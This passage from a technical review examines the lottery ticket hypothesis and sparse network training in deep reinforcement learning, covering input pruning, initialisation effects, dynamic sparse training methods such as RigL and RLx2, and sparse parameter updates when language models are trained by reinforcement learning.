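The Cart-Pole result has a physical explanation. In the equations of motion in Algorithms Books' *Cart-Pole*, the pole's angular acceleration depends on its angle, its angular velocity and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or velocity. Vischer and colleagues suggest that this is because Newton's laws are the same for a cart at rest and a cart moving at a steady speed.

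Acrobot has no such symmetry, because gravity acts on the links differently at different angles. The goal even depends on the inputs that pruning removed. According to Gymnasium's *Acrobot*, the reference page for the standard version of the task, an episode ends when −cos θ₁ − cos(θ₁ + θ₂) exceeds 1, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the joint angles. A good enough strategy can still ignore the angles, because the environment checks the goal and the agent only has to swing hard enough to reach it. Pushing the joint in the direction it is already turning adds energy, and the agent needs only a velocity to follow that rule.

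Some of Walker2D's inputs are probably redundant in the same way as the unreachable squares, because the walker moves in a vertical plane and inputs for sideways motion barely change. Other inputs can be unnecessary even though they change. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained TD3 agents on PyBullet tasks with and without the inputs that indicate whether a body part is touching the ground. Removing these inputs made no difference to the final return on Walker2D, Hopper or HalfCheetah, but lowered it on Ant, which has more points of contact. This fits the smaller share of inputs that pruning removed from Ant, although contact inputs can explain only a few of the 11 removed from Walker2D.

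### Training a dense network on the surviving inputs

Vischer and colleagues tested whether the surviving inputs are useful without the ticket's particular sparse weights. They kept the list of surviving inputs, discarded the rest of the ticket, and trained new dense networks that received only those inputs. On the maze, such a network learned as quickly as one that received all 1,200 inputs. On Cart-Pole and Acrobot, agents also trained successfully on the two surviving inputs alone.

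This is the strongest evidence in this part of the study because it doesn't depend on whether small weights are unimportant. The new agents also had to explore without the removed inputs from the first step, and this did not slow them down on the maze. That result is relevant to the concern that pruning removes what an agent needs early in training, when it is still exploring.

Reusing more of a trained agent than its input mask can work less well. Reda and colleagues removed the output layer from a trained policy network and used the remaining layers' output as the input to a new agent. The new agent learned as efficiently as usual at first but levelled off at a lower return. They suggest that the trained network had specialised in the states a skilled agent visits and could not represent those that an exploring agent meets. An input mask discards much less, since it passes the surviving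 inputs on unchanged.

The transfer test shows that the surviving inputs are sufficient, but other sets might be too. Cart-Pole has only six possible pairs of inputs, so one could train a dense agent on each pair to check whether the angle and angular velocity are the best choice. "Minimal" is therefore a little strong in "minimal task representation", Vischer and colleagues' name for the surviving inputs. The mask also saves computation only for later agents, because finding it takes a full pruning search.

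*Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds pure noise to an agent's inputs until it makes up between 80% and 99% of them, so the inputs that should be removed are known in advance. The method applies dynamic sparse training, the approach behind RLx2, to the input layer. Connections to useful inputs tend to grow large enough to survive, so the method finds the task-relevant inputs without labels for them. Here weight size does indicate how useful an input is, though the method differs from iterative magnitude pruning.

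### How the initial weights distort the result

Global pruning compares weights from different layers, which may start at very different scales. Under Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme, a layer's initial weights have standard deviation √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. Neurons with more inputs get smaller weights so that their sums don't grow with the number of inputs.

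This gives a standard deviation of 0.71 for a layer with 4 inputs, 0.125 for 128 inputs, and 0.04 for 1,200 inputs. Suppose that the weights follow a bell curve, that training has barely changed them, and that pruning removes every weight smaller than 0.05. Pruning then removes about 6% of the weights in Cart-Pole's first layer, 31% in a hidden layer with 128 inputs, and 78% in the maze's first layer. Global pruning therefore keeps most of the first layer in Cart-Pole and removes most of it in the maze, before either agent has learned anything about its inputs.

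Vischer and colleagues found that the input layer lost the largest share of its weights in the maze. The initial scale of the weights would produce much the same pattern, which weakens the evidence that most inputs are useless. But the scale can't explain which inputs the mask removed. All the weights in a layer start at the same scale, so only training could have distinguished an enemy's patrol route from the squares it never visits.

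In Cart-Pole the bias has the opposite effect and hides which inputs are useful. Suppose the weights of a useful input and a useless one all start at 0.71, and training adds 0.15 to those of the useful input and leaves the others unchanged. The weights end at 0.86 and 0.71, both far larger than most hidden-layer weights, so pruning would have to remove nearly all of the hidden layer before it removed either input's weights.

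Vischer and colleagues therefore divided the initial weights of the input layer by ten. In the same example, both weights now start at 0.071. The useful input's weight grows to 0.221 and the useless input's weight stays at 0.071, so a cut-off of 0.1 removes only the useless input. Smaller initial weights make the changes from training large relative to the starting values, and they bring the input weights low enough for the cut-off to remove some of them. With this change, pruning reliably separated the useful Cart-Pole inputs from the useless ones within a few rounds. A smaller reduction separated them more slowly, and a larger one pruned the input layer too aggressively.

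Another remedy is Xavier initialisation, which also takes into account the number of neurons a layer feeds into, m, and uses √(2/(n + m)). Assuming hidden layers of 128 neurons for Cart-Pole, and of 128 and 64 for the maze, the two schemes compare as follows:

| Layer | Kaiming | Xavier |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, first | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Cart-Pole, second | 0.125 | 0.09 |
| Maze, first | 0.04 | 0.04 |
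| Maze, second | 0.125 | 0.10 |

Xavier initialisation gives the two Cart-Pole layers nearly the same initial scale, and Vischer and colleagues report that the pruning bias then disappears. By the same formula, it would do little to even out the layers for the maze, where the first layer would still start at well under half the scale of the second.

The units of the inputs could also distort the result. During a Cart-Pole episode, the pole's angle stays within about 0.21 radians of vertical, while the cart's position can reach 2.4. To add 0.2 to a neuron's sum, an angle of 0.2 needs a weight of 1, but a position of 2 needs a weight of only 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it might remove the position partly because its values are larger. In the transfer test, agents did learn from the angle and angular velocity alone, so the position wasn't essential, but it may still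 have been useful.

### Irrelevant to which task?

Vischer and colleagues call the removed inputs "task-irrelevant". Whether that is true for Cart-Pole depends on how long the agent has to keep the pole up. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the agent fails if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. An agent that sees only the pole can't tell when the cart is about to cross that limit.

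A decent CartPole controller may be able to ignore the cart's position, because the standard episode stops after 500 steps, or 200 in the older version. The cart starts near the centre with a speed of at most 0.05. At that speed, it would drift half a unit in 500 steps of 0.02 seconds, and would need 2,400 steps to reach the edge. Balancing the pole adds some speed, so this is only a rough estimate.

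The inputs an agent needs can depend on episode length. Smith (2024), in *Implementing Online Reinforcement Learning with Clustering Neural Networks*, simulated a pole-balancing task that lasts up to 10,000 steps. A hand-set controller received only the pole's angle and pushed the cart towards the side where the pole leaned. It lasted 6,380 steps on average over 32 starting angles, and usually failed because the cart slowly drifted off the track while the pole stayed up. When the controller also received the cart's velocity, sorted into three ranges, it reached 10,000 steps from nearly every starting angle.

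Smith's cart and pole have different dimensions from the standard ones, so the step counts don't apply to the standard task. But in Smith's simulation, even the worst starts lasted about 3,000 steps. A 500-step test would have made the controller look perfect and the cart's velocity look irrelevant.

Training can also make an agent short-sighted. Vischer and colleagues trained their Cart-Pole DQN agents with a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward 50 steps ahead, or one second of simulated time, counted for about 0.5% of an immediate one. Preventing a slow drift that would end the episode several seconds later therefore adds almost nothing to the return these agents learn to maximize. Their PPO agents used a factor of 0.99, at which the same reward still counts for about 60%, so short-sightedness explains less about the PPO results. With longer episodes and a discount factor closer to one,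 pruning might keep the cart's position or velocity, and testing this would take little compute.

An input that is useful in principle can also hinder learning. When Smith's network had to learn for itself, adding the cart's velocity clearly helped in 3 of 32 runs, made little difference in 12, and hurt in about half of all runs. Smith thinks the extra input probably created more poor solutions for training to get stuck in. The network imitates biological neurons and learns by an unusual rule, so a DQN might behave differently.

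Reda and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid the positions of its joints, which can be computed from its other inputs. It learned faster but reached the same final return, so a test based only on the final return would have classed those inputs as irrelevant.

In the maze, the mask is suited only to the fixed layout. Input from an enemy square is useless only while the enemies keep to their usual routes, and an agent that gets no input from the other squares could not react if the designers moved the gaps in the wall.

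### The masks of later layers

Nobody has given a similar interpretation of the masks in later layers, and Vischer and colleagues leave it as an open question. The task's designers define what each input means, but a hidden neuron acquires its meaning during training, and that meaning may change when the ticket is retrained. Vischer and colleagues suggest pruning whole hidden neurons instead of scattered connections, which might make the remaining neurons easier to interpret.

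Nobody can yet interpret the mask in layers after the first, and how much this matters depends on the task. In a maze network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, the first layer holds about 95% of the weights, so explaining its mask explains most of the pruning. In a Cart-Pole network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, the first layer holds only 3%. It is easy to describe which two inputs survive there, but nearly all of the mask lies in the later layers.

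The permutation controls can't show which layers the advantage comes from either, because they shuffle the masks of all layers together. A more direct test would give a randomly pruned network only the inputs that survived in the ticket. If it then did as well as the ticket, choosing the right inputs would be enough to explain the lottery ticket effect. The maze version with scrambled inputs, where the mask still mattered most, suggests that choosing the right inputs would not always be enough.

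## Sparse agents that do not depend on a fixed ticket

A search for a winning ticket trains a dense agent many times over to produce one sparse network. Other methods produce a good sparse agent in a single run, and it is easy to mistake their success for support for the lottery ticket hypothesis. The hypothesis makes a narrower claim, about a subnetwork that keeps the same connections throughout, starts from the dense network's random weights and trains alone. The methods compare with that as follows:

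| Method | Start of training | During training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning ticket | Sparse, with a mask from earlier dense runs | Same connections | Sparse |
| Random fixed mask | Sparse, with a random mask | Same connections | Sparse |
| Dynamic sparse training | Sparse, with a random mask | Connections come and go | Sparse |
| Gradual pruning | Dense | Connections disappear | Sparse |
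| Sparse updates | Dense and already trained | Only some weights change | Dense |

### Random masks that never change

The simplest method picks the connections at random before training and keeps them fixed. If the resulting network performs as well as the dense one in no more training steps, it is a winning ticket by the formal definition. That would confirm the literal hypothesis but make it much less interesting, because nobody needs to search for a ticket that any random draw provides. If the network performs worse, that would not refute the hypothesis, which claims only that some mask works.

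A random mask still requires choosing how many connections each layer gets. The uniform rule gives every layer the same sparsity. Under the Erdős–Rényi rule, the share of connections a layer keeps is proportional to (a + b)/(a × b), where a and b are its numbers of inputs and outputs. This ratio is 0.066 for a layer with 16 inputs and 256 outputs and 0.0078 for a layer with 256 of each, so if the larger layer keeps 5% of its connections, the smaller one keeps about 43%.

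The Erdős–Rényi rule usually gives better agents than the uniform rule, probably because it keeps the small input and output layers well connected. For their random controls, Vischer and colleagues drew one mask across the whole network, which comes close to the uniform rule. Their tickets might have had a smaller advantage if the random masks had used better layer proportions.

### Dropping and regrowing connections

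Dynamic sparse training also starts with a random mask, but replaces some connections at regular intervals. Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET, 2018) removes the weights closest to zero and adds the same number of new connections at random. RigL (2020), short for "rigged lottery", removes weights by the same rule but adds the missing connections whose loss gradients are largest in magnitude.

The number of swaps usually shrinks over time. In one common schedule, the share of connections replaced at step t is

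ζ(t) = ½ ζ₀ (1 + cos(πt/T))

where ζ₀ is the starting share and T is the length of training. A layer of 256 by 256 weights at 95% sparsity has 3,277 connections. If ζ₀ is 50%, the first update replaces about 1,640 of them, an update halfway through replaces about 820, and the last ones replace almost none.

SET and RigL don't train a single subnetwork alone from start to finish, so their success or failure is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. A researcher could test the final mask by resetting the weights and retraining with that mask fixed, as Tan and colleagues did with RLx2.

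### The 2022 comparison

Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022), in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared random fixed masks, SET, RigL and gradual pruning at sparsities from 50% to 99%. They trained DQN on 15 Atari games, and both soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where simulated bodies learn to run or hop.

Graesser and colleagues' design avoids several weaknesses of the ticket experiments. They ran every setting at least 10 times and scored each agent by its average reward over the last 10% of evaluations instead of its best result. They also trained narrower dense networks with about as many weights as the sparse ones. They tuned each method separately, except on Atari, where that would have taken too much computation.

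Agents lost little performance up to 80–90% sparsity. Gradual pruning did best. SET and RigL often fell short of it but did much better than random fixed masks, which did poorly. Sparse networks beat small dense networks with the same number of parameters in almost all cases.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. No method matched the dense agent on Q*bert at any sparsity, but SET and RigL maintained performance especially well on Ms. Pac-Man and Humanoid. The results were clearest for SAC and DQN, which are both off-policy. PPO's scores varied much more between runs, so the study provides weaker evidence about on-policy agents.

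RigL was hardly better than SET between 50% and 95% sparsity, although it clearly beats SET on image classifiers. Graesser and colleagues suspect that the gradients are too noisy to guide it. They divided each weight's average gradient over a batch by its standard deviation and got ratios as low as 0.01. Averaging over a batch of 256 examples cuts the noise by a factor of 16, which raises a ratio of 0.01 to 0.16. The averaged gradient would then have the right sign only about 56% of the time, so RigL would be choosing connections almost at random, as SET does.

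They also varied how SAC divides a fixed number of weights between its actor and its two critics. The standard split gives the actor 34% and the critics 66%. Cutting the actor's share to 10% rarely hurt performance, while cutting the critics' share to 10–20% hurt it a lot. Debes pruned SAC's actor and critics at the same rate when searching for tickets, so pruning the critics less might have produced better tickets.

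### RLx2

Tan and colleagues argue that ordinary dynamic methods fail at very high sparsity because a small critic estimates Q-values badly. These errors harm RigL in two ways, since they enter both the training targets and the gradients that decide which connections to grow. RLx2 keeps RigL's rule, updates the mask every 10,000 steps, and makes two changes to how the critics learn.

One change is to the target. Ordinary TD3 uses one real reward and then the critic's estimate. RLx2 uses three real rewards:

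y = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, a₃)

With γ = 0.99, rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and an estimated value of 50 for the state three steps later, the target is 1 + 0 + 1.96 + 48.51 ≈ 51.5.

The gain per target is small, but it grows as errors accumulate over training. An error of 10 in the critic's estimate adds 9.7 to a three-step target and 9.9 to a one-step target. Each target also contains errors from earlier targets, so if each round of training added an error of 1 in the same direction, the total would approach 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 with one-step targets and about 34 with three-step targets.

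Longer targets have a drawback, because an older policy chose the actions that led to the later rewards. RLx2 therefore starts with one-step targets, while the policy changes quickly, and later switches permanently to three-step targets. It reached 88.1% of the dense agent's performance on average with one-step targets throughout, 99.7% with three-step targets, and 94.6% with four or five steps.

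The other change is a replay buffer of varying size. At intervals, RLx2 takes the oldest steps in the buffer and compares each stored action with the one the current policy would choose in the same state. If the stored action was a push of 0.8 and the policy would now choose 0.1, the distance is 0.7. When the average distance exceeds a threshold, RLx2 deletes the oldest steps until the average no longer exceeds it.

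Tan and colleagues tested these parts separately on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with eight runs per result. The TD3 agents kept 7.7% of their weights on average. The table gives their performance as a share of the dense agent's:

| Network | Ordinary TD3 | With RLx2's targets and buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | 57.0% | 70.1% |
| Random fixed mask | 59.3% | 83.6% |
| SET | 65.2% | 90.4% |
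| RigL | 71.4% | 99.7% (the full RLx2) |

Better value learning accounts for more of the gap between 59.3% and 99.7% than changing the mask does. It adds 24 to 28 points to any of the sparse networks, while replacing a random fixed mask with RigL adds 12 points under ordinary training and 16 with the new targets and buffer. Changing the mask can also lower the score. On Walker2d with ordinary TD3, RigL scored 35.7% and SET 39.3%, both below the random fixed mask at 42.9% and the small dense network at 60.8%.

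Tan and colleagues chose the sparsities to keep RLx2 close to the dense agent, so the gaps between the methods are more informative than the 99.7% figure. These gaps were smaller with SAC, whose agents kept 13.6% of their weights. With SAC, RLx2 reached 105.2%, SET 93.6%, RigL 93.2% and a random fixed mask 72.4%.

*Topology-Aware Revival for Efficient Sparse Training* (2026) changes the mask only once. The agent starts from an ordinary fixed mask, switches some removed connections back on at random, and then keeps the resulting mask. Layers with very few connections get the most new ones. The method sets a floor of ½N ln N connections per layer, where N is the total number of neurons on both sides of the layer. For a 256-by-256 layer the floor is about 1,600, so at 99% sparsity, with 655 connections left, the layer gains about 940.

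On continuous-control tasks with SAC and TD3, this raised final returns by up to 37.9% over fixed masks, and its median gain over dynamic methods was 13.5%. The theory behind the random choice bounds the probability that the revived connections include none of those the agent will need later. If 1% of the removed connections in the example are useful, that probability is below 0.01%. However, the expected number of useful connections recovered is only about 9 out of 650, so the bound does little to explain the gains.

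### Gradual pruning in a single run

Gradual magnitude pruning starts with a dense network and removes its smallest weights while it trains. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, applied it to DQN and to Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN, including multi-step targets. The target sparsity s* was usually 95%. Pruning began 20% of the way through training and stopped at 80%, and in between the sparsity was

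s = s* × (1 − (1 − x)³)

where x runs from 0 at the start of pruning to 1 at the end. In a run of 40 million frames (screen images), this gives:

| Frames | Sparsity |
|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% |
| 14 million | 55% |
| 20 million | 83% |
| 26 million | 94% |
| 32 million to the end | 95% |

Most of the removal happens early in the pruning period, when the agent still has plenty of training left in which to adjust.

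Obando-Ceron and colleagues used a 15-layer residual network on the same 15 Atari games as the 2022 comparison, with five runs per game. They widened the network by multiplying the number of filters in each layer. The dense agents got worse with every increase in width, while the pruned agents improved, eventually scoring close to 60% above the standard dense network for DQN and 50% above it for Rainbow. At three times the usual width, DQN kept the dense network's performance even at 99% sparsity.

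These pruned agents are not always small. Tripling the number of filters gives most convolutional layers about nine times as many weights, so keeping 5% of them leaves about 45% as many weights as in the standard dense layers. At five times the width, the pruned layers have about 25% more weights than the standard dense ones. The result is therefore at least as much about how to train a large network well as about how few weights an agent needs.

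The gains also depend on the setting. DQN improved little with its original, shallower network. Agents limited to 100,000 steps of play did not benefit, though the same agents did when they trained for 40 million frames. Pruning SAC networks five times the usual width helped on Walker2d and Ant but not on the other three tasks, and the results for PPO were similar.

Pruned agents had smaller weights, less variable Q-values and fewer dormant neurons (neurons that have almost stopped responding to any input). Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and periodic network resets target some of the same problems, but pruning beat both at every width. Lower learning rates improved the wide dense agents but did not close the gap with the pruned ones.

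Gradual pruning cannot confirm the hypothesis, because the network has all its connections for the first fifth of training and its weights are never reset to their initial values. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested the hypothesis directly. They took the final mask of a pruned DQN at three times the usual width, reset the surviving weights to their initial values and retrained with the mask fixed. The retrained agent scored below both the gradually pruned agent and the dense one.

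That counts against the claim that gradual pruning uncovers winning tickets in large DQN agents, and it fits the older view that pruned networks train badly from the start. A better mask may exist, though, so the result does not refute the hypothesis. The search used one pruning run instead of repeated rounds and did not rewind the weights, a step that deep image classifiers usually need. The reset agent also still seemed to be improving at 40 million frames, when the dense agent had started to get worse, so it might have been learning slowly.

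### Random masks in very large agents

In 2022, random fixed masks were the weakest of the four methods. In 2025, *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* reported that they are enough to make very large agents trainable. The experiments used SAC and DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, to train a simulated dog and humanoid to stand, walk, trot or run. The networks followed SimBa, a recent design with normalisation layers and residual connections.

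The standard SimBa agent has about 4.5 million weights. Dense agents improved up to about 17 million weights and got worse beyond that. Agents with 109 million weights before masking were then trained with random masks at sparsities from 10% to 90%. Performance rose with sparsity on every task, and in the hardest cases the sparse agents scored up to 40% higher than a dense agent with 109 million weights.

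The two studies found similar results for agents of ordinary size. The standard SimBa agent gained slightly from a little sparsity and lost a lot at high sparsity, as the 2022 results with random masks would suggest. At 90% sparsity it has 450,000 weights left, while the 109-million-weight agent has 10.9 million, over twice as many as the dense standard agent.

The dense networks also differ. In 2022, the dense agent was a standard one that trained well, so it was hard for a sparse network to match. The dense agent with 109 million weights trains badly. Its critic develops many dormant neurons, and resetting the network during training improves it a lot but did not help the sparse version. This suggests that the dense network loses the ability to learn from new data.

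By the formal definition, nearly any random mask of that large agent could then be a winning ticket, since the masked network beats the dense one with a fraction of the weights. That would not show that its initial weights were lucky. The undertrained classifiers of 2021 raised the same problem. The study also makes a harder comparison, with the best dense agent. Larger sparse agents with the same number of trainable weights beat that agent, so spreading the weights over more neurons does seem to help.

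The sparse start may matter as much as the missing connections. In streaming reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from each step once and stores nothing, setting most weights to zero at first but letting all of them train also made learning clearly more efficient, although the network could become dense again.

The 2025 comparison of encoders, critics and actors by Ma and colleagues limits how far any of these results generalise. At the default size, dense training, fixed masks and three kinds of changing mask gave similar results, and network design mattered more than the training method. In an agent of 362 million weights, RigL beat SET for the critic, which it had not done in most of the 2022 results, so gradients may be a better guide to which connections to grow in much larger networks.

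### Sparse updates to a pretrained language model

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (February 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a normalized score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

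The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and a sorting task. Before training, the researchers selected 1% of the parameters at random and allowed only those to change. They repeated this with 20 random selections, and nearly all matched or beat full-model training. Any two selections had about 0.5% of their combined parameters in common, as expected by chance. Performance held up with as little as 0.05% of the parameters and dropped sharply at 0.01%.

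They conclude that a pretrained model contains many tickets instead of one. But the original hypothesis does not require a ticket to be unique, and these are not tickets in its sense. A winning ticket computes f(x; m ⊙ θ), in which every weight outside the mask is zero. The network here computes f(x; θ_pre + m ⊙ δ), where θ_pre are the pretrained weights and δ the changes. The weights outside the mask keep their pretrained values and still contribute to the output, so the trained model is as dense as before and only the *update* is sparse. The results would not affect the lottery ticket hypothesis even if they held for every model and task.

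Starting from a pretrained model also changes the question, because the model has already learned a lot and reinforcement learning adjusts how it uses that knowledge. This is like an extreme form of rewinding in which the weights are reset to their values at the end of a very long training run.

The researchers attribute their result to small steps, since each update may change the model's answers only slightly. They argue that only a few directions in parameter space affect those answers much, so almost any large random selection of parameters can move the model in the needed directions. On the sorting task, they estimated about 44 such directions. This helps explain why many selections work, but it doesn't predict the threshold, since the smaller model began to fail with about 49,000 trainable parameters, over a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

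The pretrained model also influences which weights reinforcement learning changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms. The sets of changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. In one part of the network, the overlap was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against a chance level of 0.43. Rotating the pretrained weights in a way that left the model's outputs the same removed the extra overlap. The preference for certain weights therefore seems to come from structure created by pretraining, which a randomly initialised DQN does not have.

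They also warn that such training changes more weights than it appears to. Between 36% and 92% of the weights looked unchanged after reinforcement learning, but the usual number format keeps only about three significant digits, so a change of 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 is lost in rounding. With a higher learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

Researchers still disagree about whether any random selection of parameters is as good as a chosen one. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, selected parameters by their Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in each parameter alters the model's output probabilities. They calculated it before training, without using any rewards, and then trained only the top-ranked parameters of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on maths problems.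 The top 0.1% recovered 85% of the improvement from training the full model, and the top 5% recovered 99%. Random selections did much worse at every size they tried.

The learning rate might explain part of the disagreement. In the Multiple Ticket experiments, full training used a rate of 0.000001, while random selections of 1% of the parameters used a rate 100 times higher and the smallest selections up to 10,000 times higher. A random selection mostly contains parameters with little effect on the output, so training it probably requires large steps. The models and algorithms also differed, and nobody has compared random and Fisher-based selections with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

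None of these experiments includes the parts of off-policy learning that seem to make sparse agents fail. The language models had no critic or bootstrapped targets, and they learned from their own recent answers. They also needed little exploration, because a pretrained model already gets some answers right, whereas a DQN with random initial weights has to find its first rewards by chance. The Qwen3 model, for example, scored 22.65% on its maths test before any further training.
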